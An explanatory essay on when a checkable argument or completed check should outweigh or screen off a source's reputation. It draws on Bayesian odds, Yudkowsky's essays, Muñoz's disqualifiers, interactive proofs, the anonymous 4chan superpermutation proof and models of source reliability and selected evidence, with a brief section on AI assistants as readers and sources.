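# When checkable evidence should replace a source's reputation in AI reasoning

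## Reputation, evidence and what it means to check a claim

A person can come to believe that 8051 = 83 × 97 by taking someone's word for it or by multiplying. Until they check, the source's reputation matters, because a number theorist is very probably right about a factorisation, while a stranger might be guessing. But anyone who follows the steps 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97 can see that the claim is true and no longer needs to rely on the source's reputation.

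Few beliefs are as easy to settle as the multiplication. Much of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from other people's say-so, which philosophers call testimony (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, reports that philosophers who disagree about how testimony justifies belief mostly agree on its importance, since it may be the only way to get knowledge as deep and broad as people credit themselves with. The difficulty is working out how closely other claims resemble the multiplication.

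### Telling, showing and reputation

Paul Grice distinguished meaning something from showing it, and *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) illustrates the difference with a seashell. If a man says he has a seashell in his pocket, his listener's reason to believe it is his word, but if he opens the pocket, she can see the shell. An explicit argument falls between the two. The speaker asserts the conclusion but expects the listener to accept it because it follows from the premises, without having to trust him. For example, any listener who can multiply can check that 8051 = 83 × 97.

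Reputation is what a receiver knows about a source before examining the present claim, including the source's track record, credentials and motives. Sperber and colleagues write that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. These two parts of reputation vary independently. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) uses the example of a carpenter who knows which wood suits which job but may know nothing about neurosurgery. If she also has surplus stock to sell, she may knowingly recommend the wrong wood.

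Reputation is evidence about a source, but it can also be undeserved and therefore mislead. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman distinguishes objective experts, who hold a substantial body of truths in their field and can apply it to new questions, from reputational experts, whom many people believe to be experts whether or not they are.

Checkable evidence is evidence that the receiver can test without relying on the source's word. A completed check is a test that someone has carried out in full and whose error rate is known to be very low. The difference matters in practice because evidence can be checkable before anyone has checked it, as with a proof that nobody has read.

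### Degrees of checkability

Multiplication is among the easiest claims to check. It takes a minute with a pencil, and the result doesn't depend on who made the claim. Confirming the factors of a number is also much easier than finding them. Someone who divides 8051 by the primes in order fails 22 times before finding that 83 divides it. Computer scientists build software that uses this asymmetry. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) define a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, an easily verified proof (a "witness") that no bug has spoiled that output. Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, gives the example of a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. A conventional program prints only yes or no, while a certifying program prints the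 colouring if the answer is yes and, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of points, which can't be coloured this way. The user can confirm either answer without trusting the program. Mehlhorn traces the idea back to al-Khwarizmi's work on multiplication.

To rerun someone else's computation, the receiver needs the code, the inputs and enough computing power. If she gets the same numbers, she has learned that the program gives that output, but not that it is a good model of a bridge or an economy. With a dataset, she can redo the statistics and catch an arithmetic mistake or a badly chosen test, but she still has to trust that the researchers collected the data as they describe. An experiment can in principle be checked by repeating it, but that may take a laboratory and a year, and if the result differs, it is not obvious which laboratory made the mistake.

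Private observations are at the far end. If a witness says she saw a particular man leave a building at midnight, a listener cannot go back and observe the event. The listener can still find out, as Goldman notes, whether she was at the scene and how good her eyesight is, but these checks test the witness rather than what she saw.

How checkable a claim is depends on who receives it and when. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice can't access its truth and exoteric when the novice can judge it, and he stresses that the same statement can be both, relative to different positions. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anyone there will be able to tell. Such cases let a novice build up a track record for an expert by counting how many of her earlier predictions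 came true.

Checking a claim also requires understanding the argument for it. A novice watching two experts argue may be unable to judge any of the premises, yet notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as indirect justification, because the novice infers from the performance that one expert probably knows more. The performance is real evidence, though a well-coached witness can fake the fluency. But a receiver who mistakes it for a check of the claim has gone back to judging the speaker.

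### Odds, screening off and outweighing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 7 to 5 mean a chance of 7 in 12. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives as the odds ratio rule:

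odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

When the evidence is that a claim passed a check, the bottom of the fraction is the false-pass rate, the share of false claims that pass the check.

Casting out nines, an old partial check on multiplication, illustrates the rule. To check that 83 × 97 = 8051, we add up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit remains. 83 gives 11 and then 2, and 97 gives 16 and then 7. Multiplying 2 by 7 gives 14, which reduces to 5. The digits of 8051 also add up to 14, which reduces to 5, so the results match. A correct product always produces a match, but so does a wrong one if the error is a multiple of nine. If errors fall evenly, that is one wrong product in nine, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9.

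Suppose that a receiver starts with even odds on the stranger's claim and 99 to 1 odds in favor of the number theorist's, and that a full multiplication by machine lets through one false claim in a million.

| | Stranger | Number theorist |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 to 1 (50%) | 99 to 1 (99%) |
| Casting out nines only | 9 to 1 (90%) | 891 to 1 (99.9%) |
| Full multiplication only | 1,000,000 to 1 (99.9999%) | 99,000,000 to 1 (99.999999%) |

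The gap between the two speakers shrinks from 49 percentage points to about ten, and then to about a ten-thousandth of a point, which is too small to affect any decision about a factorisation. Yet in every row the number theorist's odds are still 99 times the stranger's. This is outweighing, in which strong evidence leaves a weaker factor with little effect even though that factor still carries information.

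Screening off is a stricter relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits the term to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a barometer. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a drop in the mercury and a storm, so a low reading is a good sign of bad weather. But for someone who already knows that the pressure has fallen, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm. Pressure screens off the barometer from the weather. Applied to a claim and its source, the condition is:

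P(claim, given evidence and reputation) = P(claim, given evidence)

In other words, the claim and the source's reputation are conditionally independent given the evidence. For someone who knows the evidence, learning the source's reputation does not change the probability that the claim is true.

With screening off, reputation has no effect left at all; with outweighing, it has an effect too small to notice. The difference shows up when the evidence is only middling. Say a colleague announces that it will rain, having read a forecast on her phone, and then hands over the phone. The forecast may be right only 70% of the time. If it was her sole ground, her confidence adds nothing to it, and that would be just as true of a worse forecast. Outweighing offers no such guarantee. Replace the full multiplication with casting out nines, and the speaker's reputation is worth ten percentage points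 again. (A check that never erred would take both speakers to certainty and leave reputation nothing to add, but people mistype and machines have bugs.)

The table also assumes that the check is equally hard for every source to fool. Whether a claim is true or false, its chance of passing must not depend on who made it. Casting out nines violates this assumption. Swapping two digits never changes their sum, so 8015 passes just as 8051 does, and a dishonest source who knows which check the receiver uses can get false products through every time. Interactive proofs, a tool from cryptography, are designed to prevent this. A prover tries to convince a verifier through a series of questions and answers. The definition in slides from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning covers "any lying prover", so whatever the prover's strategy, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a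 small fixed probability. An honest prover can always get a true claim accepted. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore at least one divided by that probability, even when the prover is a known cheat.

### Truth, omission and where to look

People arguing about whether a source's reputation should count often treat three questions as one: whether a claim is true, whether the source has left something out, and which claims are worth checking. A completed check can make reputation irrelevant to the first question while leaving it fully relevant to the other two.

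A company that sells factoring software might publish ten correct factorisations. Anyone can check them by multiplying the factors, whether or not the company is honest. Its honesty still matters a great deal in judging whether the software works, because the company may have run it a hundred times and discarded ninety failures. The ten published results are selected evidence, which the source chose from a larger body that the receiver has not seen.

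The same difficulty arises in mathematics. Some tests of whether a very large number is prime use randomly drawn numbers to try to show that it is composite. If many draws fail to do so, the number is almost certainly prime. A reader can repeat every calculation in such an argument, but, as *Deductive proofs* (2012), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, points out, she must also trust that the author did not cherry-pick the numbers. She can check this type of result by drawing fresh numbers herself, but a reader of a drug trial has no such easy remedy. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures do not show why. Companies may have buried bad results, slanted their conclusions, or paid for trials of more promising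 drugs. A reader who rechecked the statistics in each paper could find no errors and still be unable to tell these explanations apart, so knowing who paid remains useful to her.

When a receiver can't check every claim, reputation can help her choose which to check. If she can check a hundred claims, and half of one group's claims are true but only one in a hundred of another's, she will confirm about fifty truths by starting with the first group and about one by starting with the second, even if her checks are perfect. Mathematicians refuse in print to accept a theorem on anyone's authority, but Easwaran observes in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that they use heuristic arguments to decide which conjectures to work on, and that they will accept an expert's word outside official publication. Reputation is itself hard to assess well. Sperber and colleagues argue that trust should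 ideally depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but that such precise calibration takes mental effort, and people commonly fall back on a general impression of the speaker.

### Why the matter is pressing for AI assistants

An AI assistant that searches the web to answer a question may read a textbook, a press release and an anonymous forum post within seconds, and the forum post may be the one that is right. A person would usually trust the textbook, which is sensible when checking would take an afternoon. The assistant can often run the code or redo the sum before it replies. If it relies on reputation anyway, it gives up accuracy it could easily have had, and anyone who fakes a reputation can mislead it, for example by typing "professor of number theory" above a false factorisation. But no assistant can repeat a clinical trial mid-conversation or recover what a witness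 saw at midnight. For claims like those it needs reputation as much as any human reader does, so it should not ignore sources altogether.

Assistants are sources as well as readers. Someone who gets a factorisation from a language model must decide whether to believe it, as a listener must with a speaker, and can infer only a limited amount about that answer from the model's average accuracy. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise, describes an attempt to adapt interactive proofs so that a language model would prove its answer to a verifier.

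One view of how to combine reputation and evidence is that reputation adds nothing once the receiver has fully understood the evidence, because an expert's belief is connected to the truth only through the evidence behind it. On another view, the receiver should always take the source into account, as in the Bayesian model that Madsen and colleagues tested on human participants, where an unexpected report changes both belief in the claim and trust in the source. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a third view, preemption, on which an authority's judgment replaces the receiver's own reasons instead of being added to them.

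## The view that checked evidence makes reputation irrelevant

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the first of these views in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with two stories about a listener, Arthur. In the first, Barry, a famous geologist, makes a counterintuitive claim about rocks without giving any reason, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, makes an equally counterintuitive claim about rocks, and Arthur gives it 10%. In the second story, David and Ernie make claims about physics and explain their reasons. Arthur gives David's claim 90% because his explanation is detailed and includes references, but gives Ernie's 10% because his explanation relies on several unsupported steps.

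So far, authority has shifted Arthur's belief in one story exactly as much as argument has in the other. The results differ once he learns what was missing from each story. He asks Barry and Charles for full technical cases, finds them equally good, and confirms that the references check out. He asks David and Ernie for their credentials, which turn out to be roughly equal, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky argues that Barry's lead over Charles should then shrink to a minor one at best, while David should keep a great advantage over Ernie. Authority adds very little once someone fully knows the argument, but the argument is still worth hearing when someone knows only the authority.

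Expressing the example in odds shows how strong this claim is. Barry starts at 9 to 1 and Charles at 1 to 9, so Barry's odds are 81 times as good. If reputation and argument were independent evidence, Barry's odds would stay 81 times as good however strong an argument they both gave. With a likelihood ratio of 100, for example, he would reach 900 to 1 (99.9%) and Charles about 11 to 1 (92%). On Yudkowsky's view, both should end up in nearly the same place, because Barry's word was mainly a sign that a good argument existed. Arthur therefore learns little when Barry produces the argument, since he had largely assumed it existed, but a great deal when Charles does.

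### The sprinkler and the arrows

Suppose one fact gives a claim a probability of 90% and another gives it 9%. Those two numbers aren't enough to calculate the probability given both facts, because it also depends on how the facts are related. In Yudkowsky's example, a sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the sidewalk is slippery from one minute after it starts until just after it finishes. If the sprinkler is on, the chance that the sidewalk is slippery is 90%. The sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, so given only that it is night, the chance is 10% of 90%, or 9%. Given both facts, the chance is 90%, the same as given only that the sprinkler is on.

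The reason is visible in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

night → sprinkler → slippery sidewalk

Night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler, so anyone who knows whether the sprinkler is on can ignore the hour. The direction of the arrows matters. With two dice, both arrows point at the sum:

first die → sum ← second die

Knowing that the first die shows a six doesn't help someone predict the second, unless they also know that the sum is seven, in which case the second must show a one. Learning the middle fact breaks the connection in the sprinkler diagram but creates one in the dice diagram. D-separation is the general rule for reading such independences off a diagram, and Yudkowsky refers readers to books by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the details.

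His diagram for claims and experts has the same shape as the sprinkler's:

truth → argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favor, and those arguments persuade experts. Someone who knows only that an expert believes a claim can infer that there is probably a good argument for it, and therefore that it is probably true. Once they have the argument itself, they no longer need to infer it from the expert's belief, so the argument screens off the belief, meaning that the belief adds no further evidence.

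Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Hug the Query* (2007), advises looking for evidence as close to the question as possible. When the Wright brothers say that their plane will fly, someone who compares authorities will side with the physicist Lord Kelvin against two bicycle mechanics. Someone who can follow the brothers' calculations, and who asks to see Kelvin's, needs to rely much less on either side's reputation, especially as Kelvin probably had no calculations to show. Someone who watches the plane take off can, for most purposes, ignore the calculations too.

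### Whether authority could screen off argument instead

One commenter on the essay objected that it assumes its conclusion. He wrote that by rearranging a few words, he could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. He cited the medieval Scholastics, for whom, in his view, authority determined what counted as evidence.

Another commenter replied that causation runs from reality through evidence to experts' beliefs, since evidence often changes what experts believe but their beliefs never change the evidence. In the sprinkler example, someone who knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about whether the sidewalk is slippery from hearing that it is night. For someone who knows only that it is night, learning that the sprinkler is on raises the chance of a slippery sidewalk from 9% to 90%. Knowing whether it is night would make the sprinkler irrelevant only if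 the sprinkler ran all night and never by day. Similarly, an expert's belief would make the argument irrelevant only if it were a perfect guide to how good the argument was, and experts make mistakes.

Some of the asymmetry would remain even with a perfect guide. In *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, the philosopher Daniel Muñoz (2018) imagines that Alice tells him Bob has written to her with some news. Her word is a good reason to believe the news. Then she shows him the letter. His belief can now rest on Bob's word alone, and he no longer needs Alice's report, although nothing has discredited her and the letter confirms what she said. Muñoz calls the letter a disqualifier, meaning evidence that makes other evidence unnecessary without refuting or undermining it.

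He uses the example of two thermometers behind a curtain to argue that this is different from screening off. The first tracks the weather, the second copies the first, and both are certain to be right. Anyone who sees 100° on either one is already certain of the temperature, so in terms of probability each reading screens off the other. But the second thermometer bears on the weather only through the first, so someone who sees just the second has to rely on both, while someone who sees the first can ignore the second. An expert who never misjudged an argument would be like the second thermometer. Her belief would screen off the argument, as the objector wanted, but it would still bear on the claim only through the argument.

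Muñoz cares about this for a practical reason. Suppose someone warns him that Alice can't be trusted. Unless his belief rests on the letter alone, he has to rethink it, only to reach the same conclusion. Relying on Alice as well wouldn't protect him against bad news about Bob either, because her report is no more reliable than the letter it describes.

Muñoz also describes cases that favor the objector. If a guru who is certain to speak the truth says a wall is red, a person who has heard the guru learns nothing more by looking at the wall. Muñoz adds that no such gurus exist. A more realistic exception is a newspaper that reprints a news agency's story. A reader who has seen the agency's original should still give the newspaper some weight if its editors probably vetted the story before printing it. An expert who repeats an argument may likewise have tested it in ways that the receiver has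 not. Muñoz therefore expects most real disqualification to be partial, so that the more distant source loses some of its weight but not all of it.

### Conditions and concessions

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on two conditions. The receiver must know enough to follow the argument, since otherwise it is only "impressive noises" and the receiver can judge it only by who is speaking. The argument must also include everything that persuaded the speaker, including every inferential step and any authorities the speaker relied on. This is why David and Ernie both say they have given the best explanation they could give to anyone.

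People often can't tell whether they meet the first condition. A commenter describes a high-school student who studies every step of a proof and finds nothing wrong, after which a mathematician glances at it and calls it invalid. To the student, the failed check feels just like a successful one. Another commenter, writing about 17 years after the essay, complained that popular cranks exploit this because their audiences wrongly believe they can judge technical arguments. Yudkowsky offered global warming as a case where his advice fails. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check the evidence alone will do even worse than one who tries to pick the right authority.

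Yudkowsky makes two concessions about the second condition. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a receiver can't make up for that by studying the evidence the speaker did consider. (This is a bigger worry when the speaker has selected the evidence.) Judging how strong a step is may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. So he thinks it right to give a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more credence when it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than when it comes from himself. But a stronger argument easily outweighs this advantage. He reports finding a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra counted for more than Jaynes's authority.

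With these concessions, he defends something closer to outweighing than to strict screening off in everyday cases. The economist Robin Hanson pressed the point in a comment, writing that people give a full technical case to an audience able to follow it only in a few rare technical areas. Even then, he wrote, the stated arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced the speaker. In the diagram, this means a second path runs from the truth to the expert's belief through grounds the expert never mentions, and hearing the stated argument does not block that path.

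Yudkowsky replied that this was "surely true", and argued instead from human habits. He wrote that people give authority too much credence when they can partly evaluate the arguments, and that experts themselves follow the majority and miss errors in mathematics. He agreed that it would be a mistake to believe a layman's plausible words over mathematics one can't understand, but thought it generally wiser to rely more on argument wherever one can. The diagram can't support this rule, because the rule depends on which way people usually err. Yudkowsky gave examples but no measurements, and another commenter in the thread saw no overall bias in either direction.

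### Proofs that need no trust

Mathematics comes closest to meeting both conditions. A valid proof has no undiscovered counterevidence, and any unstated reasons its author had for believing the theorem don't matter. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will come to believe the conclusion just by considering the steps. The reader doesn't need to know how the author arrived at the steps, and so doesn't need to trust the author.

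Easwaran developed the idea to answer a puzzle raised by another philosopher, Don Fallis. Mathematicians accept proofs with gaps and proofs so long that they almost certainly contain mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure, runs to around 10,000 pages, and no single person has followed all of it. Yet mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs whose chance of error is far smaller. The Miller–Rabin test for primes checks a number using randomly chosen smaller numbers. Each check detects a composite number at least three quarters of the time, so a composite number has less than one chance in a million of passing ten checks.

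So mathematicians draw the line by whether a reader can check the argument herself, not by how certain the result is. A reader of the 10,000-page proof may take many parts on trust, but she could check any one of them, whereas a reader of the probabilistic proof has to take the author's word that the draws were random. Easwaran sees the benefit of checkable arguments as mainly social. If every argument is open to inspection, the community doesn't need to grant anyone special authority, and it can find old mistakes when standards of rigor rise.

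Transferability has limits even within mathematics. An analyst who learns that her problem is equivalent to a question in set theory will usually take set theorists' word for what is known about it. Easwaran also presents transferability mainly as a description of what mathematicians accept, and leaves open whether they are right to insist on it. Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the shared goals that transferability serves do not explain why mathematicians completely reject probabilistic proofs.

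### A theorem by an anonymous poster

On 16 September 2011, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mystery Math Whiz and Novelist Advance Permutation Problem* (2018), a fan of the anime series *The Melancholy of Haruhi Suzumiya* asked a question on the online forum 4chan. The 14 episodes of the first season had appeared in several different orders. What was the shortest list of episodes that would let a viewer see them in every possible order? Mathematicians call such a list a superpermutation. For three episodes, 123121321 contains all six orders in nine viewings. Within an hour an anonymous poster had given a lower bound for any number of episodes n:

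n! + (n − 1)! + (n − 2)! + n − 3

n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For 14 episodes, the bound is 93,884,313,611 viewings. For three episodes, it is 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9, the length of the list above.

In the argument, a superpermutation is a walk from one order to the next, and each step adds one or more symbols to the list. Moving from 231 to 312 adds one symbol, and moving from 231 to 132 adds two. A one-symbol step only rotates the order, so it stays within a class of n orders that are rotations of one another. There are (n − 1)! of these classes. Going round a whole class, leaving it by a two-symbol step, and repeating this traces a loop through n(n − 1) orders, so a walk that visits all n! orders must enter at least (n − 2)! loops.

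In the version that Anonymous 4chan Poster, Houston and colleagues (2018) wrote up as *A lower bound on the length of the shortest superpattern*, the proof keeps three counts: orders visited, classes completed (counted once the walk takes its next step) and loops entered. The cost of the walk is always at least the sum of these counts minus two. At the start the cost is zero and the counts are one, zero and one, so the statement holds. It then remains true after every step:

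- A one-symbol step raises the sum by at most one. It enters no new loop, and if it reaches a new order, the walk had not yet completed the class.
- A two-symbol step raises the sum by at most two, because a walk that has just completed a class and takes a two-symbol step lands in a loop it has already entered.
- A longer step costs at least three and raises each count by at most one.

A full walk visits n! orders, completes at least (n − 1)! − 1 classes before its last step and enters at least (n − 2)! loops. Adding up the counts and the n symbols of the first order gives the bound, regardless of who thought of the argument.

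Mathematicians did little with the post for seven years. The mathematician Nathaniel Johnston found a copy on an anime fan site through a web search. Quanta Magazine dates this to a few days after the original post, while Scientific American's *How Anime Fans Stumbled upon a Mathematical Proof* dates it to 2013. He found the argument plausible but did not check it carefully. In a later blog post, *"Obvious" Does Not Imply "True"*, he linked to it as a "not-so-pretty proof sketch". The poster's anonymity may not have been the main obstacle. Engen and Vatter (2018), in *Containing all permutations*, write that the argument was far from what most mathematicians would consider a proof, and that its bound was well below what everyone then believed to be the exact answer, 1! + 2! + … + n!. The mathematician Robin Houston disproved that formula in 2014 with a list of 872 symbols for six episodes,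 one fewer than the formula predicts. The old post became important in October 2018, when the novelist Greg Egan proved an upper bound that exceeds the anonymous lower bound by only (n − 3)!.

A discussion thread that Houston (2018) started, *The lower bound n! + (n-1)! + (n-2)! + (n-3)*, records how the anonymous proof was checked. Houston had not understood the argument, so he wrote his own proof and posted it on 20 October. Egan found a hole in it the same day. Houston then went back to the anonymous proof, where the hardest part was defining which loops a walk has visited, and two days later he had a definition that worked. Egan went through the result and found no flaw. Another mathematician, Jay Pantone, had independently worked through the original and thought he saw a small gap in Houston's version, but the two men were just turning lists into walks in different ways. By 25 October,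 Houston, Pantone and Vince Vatter had a three-page proof that listed "Anonymous 4chan Poster" as its first author.

Anyone judging by reputation would have trusted Houston's own proof over the anonymous one, since Houston was a named mathematician who had already made a breakthrough on the problem. But Houston's proof failed, and the anonymous one passed checking. That check took several capable people most of a week because the author had explained the argument badly. Houston's 872-symbol list was much easier to check, since a short program can confirm that it contains all 720 orders. A program can also check the lists in Epoch AI's *Short Superpermutations over 8, 9, and 10*, a problem set for AI models, without information about how the model found them.

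## The view that the source still counts after the evidence is seen

Houston and his colleagues could ignore who had written the 4chan post because nothing left out of a valid proof could make its conclusion false. Most evidence lacks this guarantee. A clinical trial, a set of accounts or a product demonstration can pass every check a receiver makes and still mislead her. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, write that from a Bayesian point of view "source considerations should arguably always play a part". On this view, the receiver should combine what she learns from checking the evidence with what she knows about the source, even if one of them turns out to contribute very little.

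### A source that may be guessing

A simple model shows how to combine a source's reliability with the evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) developed it in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* for laboratory instruments that may or may not work. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) set out the version for a person who reports directly on a claim in *Formal models of source reliability*. The receiver assigns probability r to the source being reliable. A reliable source says "true" whenever the claim is true and never when it is false. An unreliable source says "true" with probability a, whether or not the claim is true.

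If the claim is true, the receiver hears "true" from a reliable source every time and from an unreliable one with probability a. If the claim is false, she hears it only from an unreliable source. So:

P("true" if the claim is true) = r + a(1 − r)

P("true" if the claim is false) = a(1 − r)

likelihood ratio = [r + a(1 − r)] ÷ [a(1 − r)]

Suppose a = 0.5 and the claim starts at even odds. A source with r = 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so its assertion raises the claim's probability to 90%. A source with r = 0.1 has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.2, which raises the probability to 55%. These percentages are also the shares of such claims that each source gets right, because a guess is right half the time.

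A source's motive can affect a. A salesman who recommends nearly everything has an a close to 1. With r still at 0.8, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to about 5.4. Lowering a to 0.1, for a source who rarely endorses anything without good reason, raises the ratio to 41.

In a diagram, the model has the shape of the two dice rather than the sprinkler:

claim → report ← reliability

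Before the source speaks, the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source are independent. Once the receiver has heard the report, each bears on the other, so she has to revise her opinion of both. If the claim had probability h beforehand, then after the source says "true":

P(source is reliable) = hr ÷ [hr + a(1 − r)]

If the receiver gave the claim only a 10% chance of being true and trusted the source at 80%, the report raises the claim to 50% and lowers her trust to 44%. Her trust falls because a reliable source would rarely say something so unlikely, while a guesser would say it half the time whether or not it was true.

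A completed check can reverse that loss of trust. If the claim turns out to be true beyond reasonable doubt, the source's reliability rises from 44% to about 89%, higher than where it began. If the claim turns out to be false, reliability falls to zero, which is too harsh for real people, because a reliable source in this model never makes a mistake. Merdes and colleagues compare the model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which the receiver spreads her belief over every degree of reliability, from always right through guessing to always wrong. In Olsson's model, if she thinks a source is usually wrong, she becomes less confident in a claim when the source asserts it.

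Merdes and colleagues also separate two ways of learning how reliable a source is. The receiver can compare the source's past claims with what happened, or she can judge the source by how well its claims fit what she already believes. The second method can be used far more often, but it lowers her trust in a source that is right where she is wrong. After simulating both models, they conclude that neither solves the problem of establishing a stranger's reliability from the stranger's own statements. Checks help because they supply known outcomes to compare with the source's claims.

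### Adding a check

Suppose the receiver now runs her own check, which passes 99% of true claims and 0.1% of false ones. For now, we assume its errors don't depend on who made the claim. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990. The table also includes a weak check with a likelihood ratio of 3 for comparison. The claim starts at even odds in every row.

| | Source with r = 0.8 | Source with r = 0.1 |
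|---|---|---|
| Report only | 9 to 1 (90%) | 1.2 to 1 (55%) |
| Report and feeble check | 27 to 1 (96%) | 3.7 to 1 (79%) |
| Report and strong check | 8,910 to 1 (99.99%) | 1,210 to 1 (99.92%) |

After the weak check, the better source is still 17 percentage points ahead. After the strong check, its lead is less than a tenth of a point, although its odds are about 7.4 times as good in every row. That small lead hardly matters for one claim, but someone who accepts a million claims would make about 110 errors with the better source and about 830 with the other.

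The table multiplies the source's likelihood ratio by the check's, which is correct only if the two are separate evidence. If the better source believed the claim only because it had run the same check and got the same result, multiplying 9 by 990 would count that evidence twice. Yudkowsky's diagram, which puts the argument between the truth and the expert, would then be the right one. If the source also had grounds that the check doesn't cover, as Hanson thought was usual, its word would still add evidence. The two views therefore differ more on how often a receiver sees everything the source relied on than on probability.

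It also matters who ran the check. A doctor who reads a blood test usually hasn't done the test herself. She has a report from a laboratory, which may have mixed up the samples. Bovens and Hartmann's original model covers this case, because it places a piece of evidence between the hypothesis and the report. If the evidence has probability p when the hypothesis is true and q when it is false, the report has this likelihood ratio:

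[pr + a(1 − r)] ÷ [qr + a(1 − r)]

With the strong check (p = 0.99, q = 0.001), a source with r = 0.1 who merely announces that the claim passed brings its probability to 55%, and a source with r = 0.8 brings it to 90%. Asserting the claim without mentioning a check would have done just as well, and a stronger check would not help. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, describe this as a levelling out, in which evidence from a partly reliable source can change a belief only so far, however strong the evidence would be if the receiver could be sure of it. When the receiver runs the strong check herself, this limit no longer applies, and a pass brings the weak source's claim to 99.92%.

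### What a passed check can miss

A check covers only the evidence that the source presented. Suppose a buyer is looking at a used car whose service records show regular oil changes, and a garage confirms every entry. One in five cars of this age has a failing gearbox, and the records don't cover gearboxes. If the gearbox were failing, a mechanic she trusts would mention it nine times in ten, but the dealer would mention it only one time in ten. When the mechanic shows her the records and says nothing about the gearbox, the chance that it is sound rises from 80% to about 98%. When the dealer does the same, it rises to about 82%. The confirmed records are identical in both cases, but the buyer learns more from the mechanic's silence because the mechanic would probably have mentioned a failing gearbox.

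Hahn and colleagues describe a similar effect in letters of reference. A letter that calls an applicant punctual and polite can lower a reader's opinion of his suitability for a university place, even though both qualities are good. The effect depends on who wrote the letter. A writer who knows the applicant's academic work would have praised it if it deserved praise, so the omission is informative. The same words from someone who doesn't know his work may have no effect.

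Sources can also build evidence to pass a particular check, as a dishonest source can beat casting out nines by swapping digits. Suppose the source with r = 0.1 learns how the strong check works and shapes its false claims so that 30% of them pass instead of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 990 to 3.3, which makes the strong check about as useful against this source as the feeble one. The probability that a claim that passes is true drops from 99.92% to about 80%.

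The receiver seldom knows whether a source has done this. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that it has, she should use the average false-pass rate, 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 3.1%. The claim's probability then rises to 97.5%. Nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility of cheating, which she can judge only from what she knows about the source, such as its motives, its skill and its record of cheating. She could also switch to a check that even a cheating source can rarely fool, such as an interactive proof, and that record would no longer matter.

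### Selected evidence

A source can mislead without faking anything. Suppose a company tests a worthless supplement on 20 separate health outcomes, using the usual 5% standard, under which a test of something with no effect comes out positive one time in twenty. The chance that all 20 tests come out negative is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The company can publish that result with the data attached, and a reader who reruns the analysis will get the same number.

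Her check was sound, but she has misjudged how strongly the result supports the supplement. If she believes that the company ran a single test, a positive result is up to 20 times as likely when the supplement works as when it doesn't, and can raise a 50% probability that it works to 95%. If she knows that the company ran 20 tests and would have published any success, a positive result is at most 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.6, times as likely, and can raise that 50% only to 61%. The data are the same in both cases, and only her knowledge of how they reached her has changed.

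Yudkowsky discusses the problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A coin comes up heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, with equal probability. Someone flips it ten times and then announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer to how likely the coin is to favor heads is that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The arithmetic bears him out:

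- If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing the results, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of heads, or 89%.
- If he always names three heads when there are at least three to name, the probability is about 59%.
- If he names every head there was, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is about 6%.

The receiver therefore has to consider both that these flips were heads and that this speaker chose to tell her about them. A video of the three flips would confirm the announcement but wouldn't help her work out which of the three probabilities is right.

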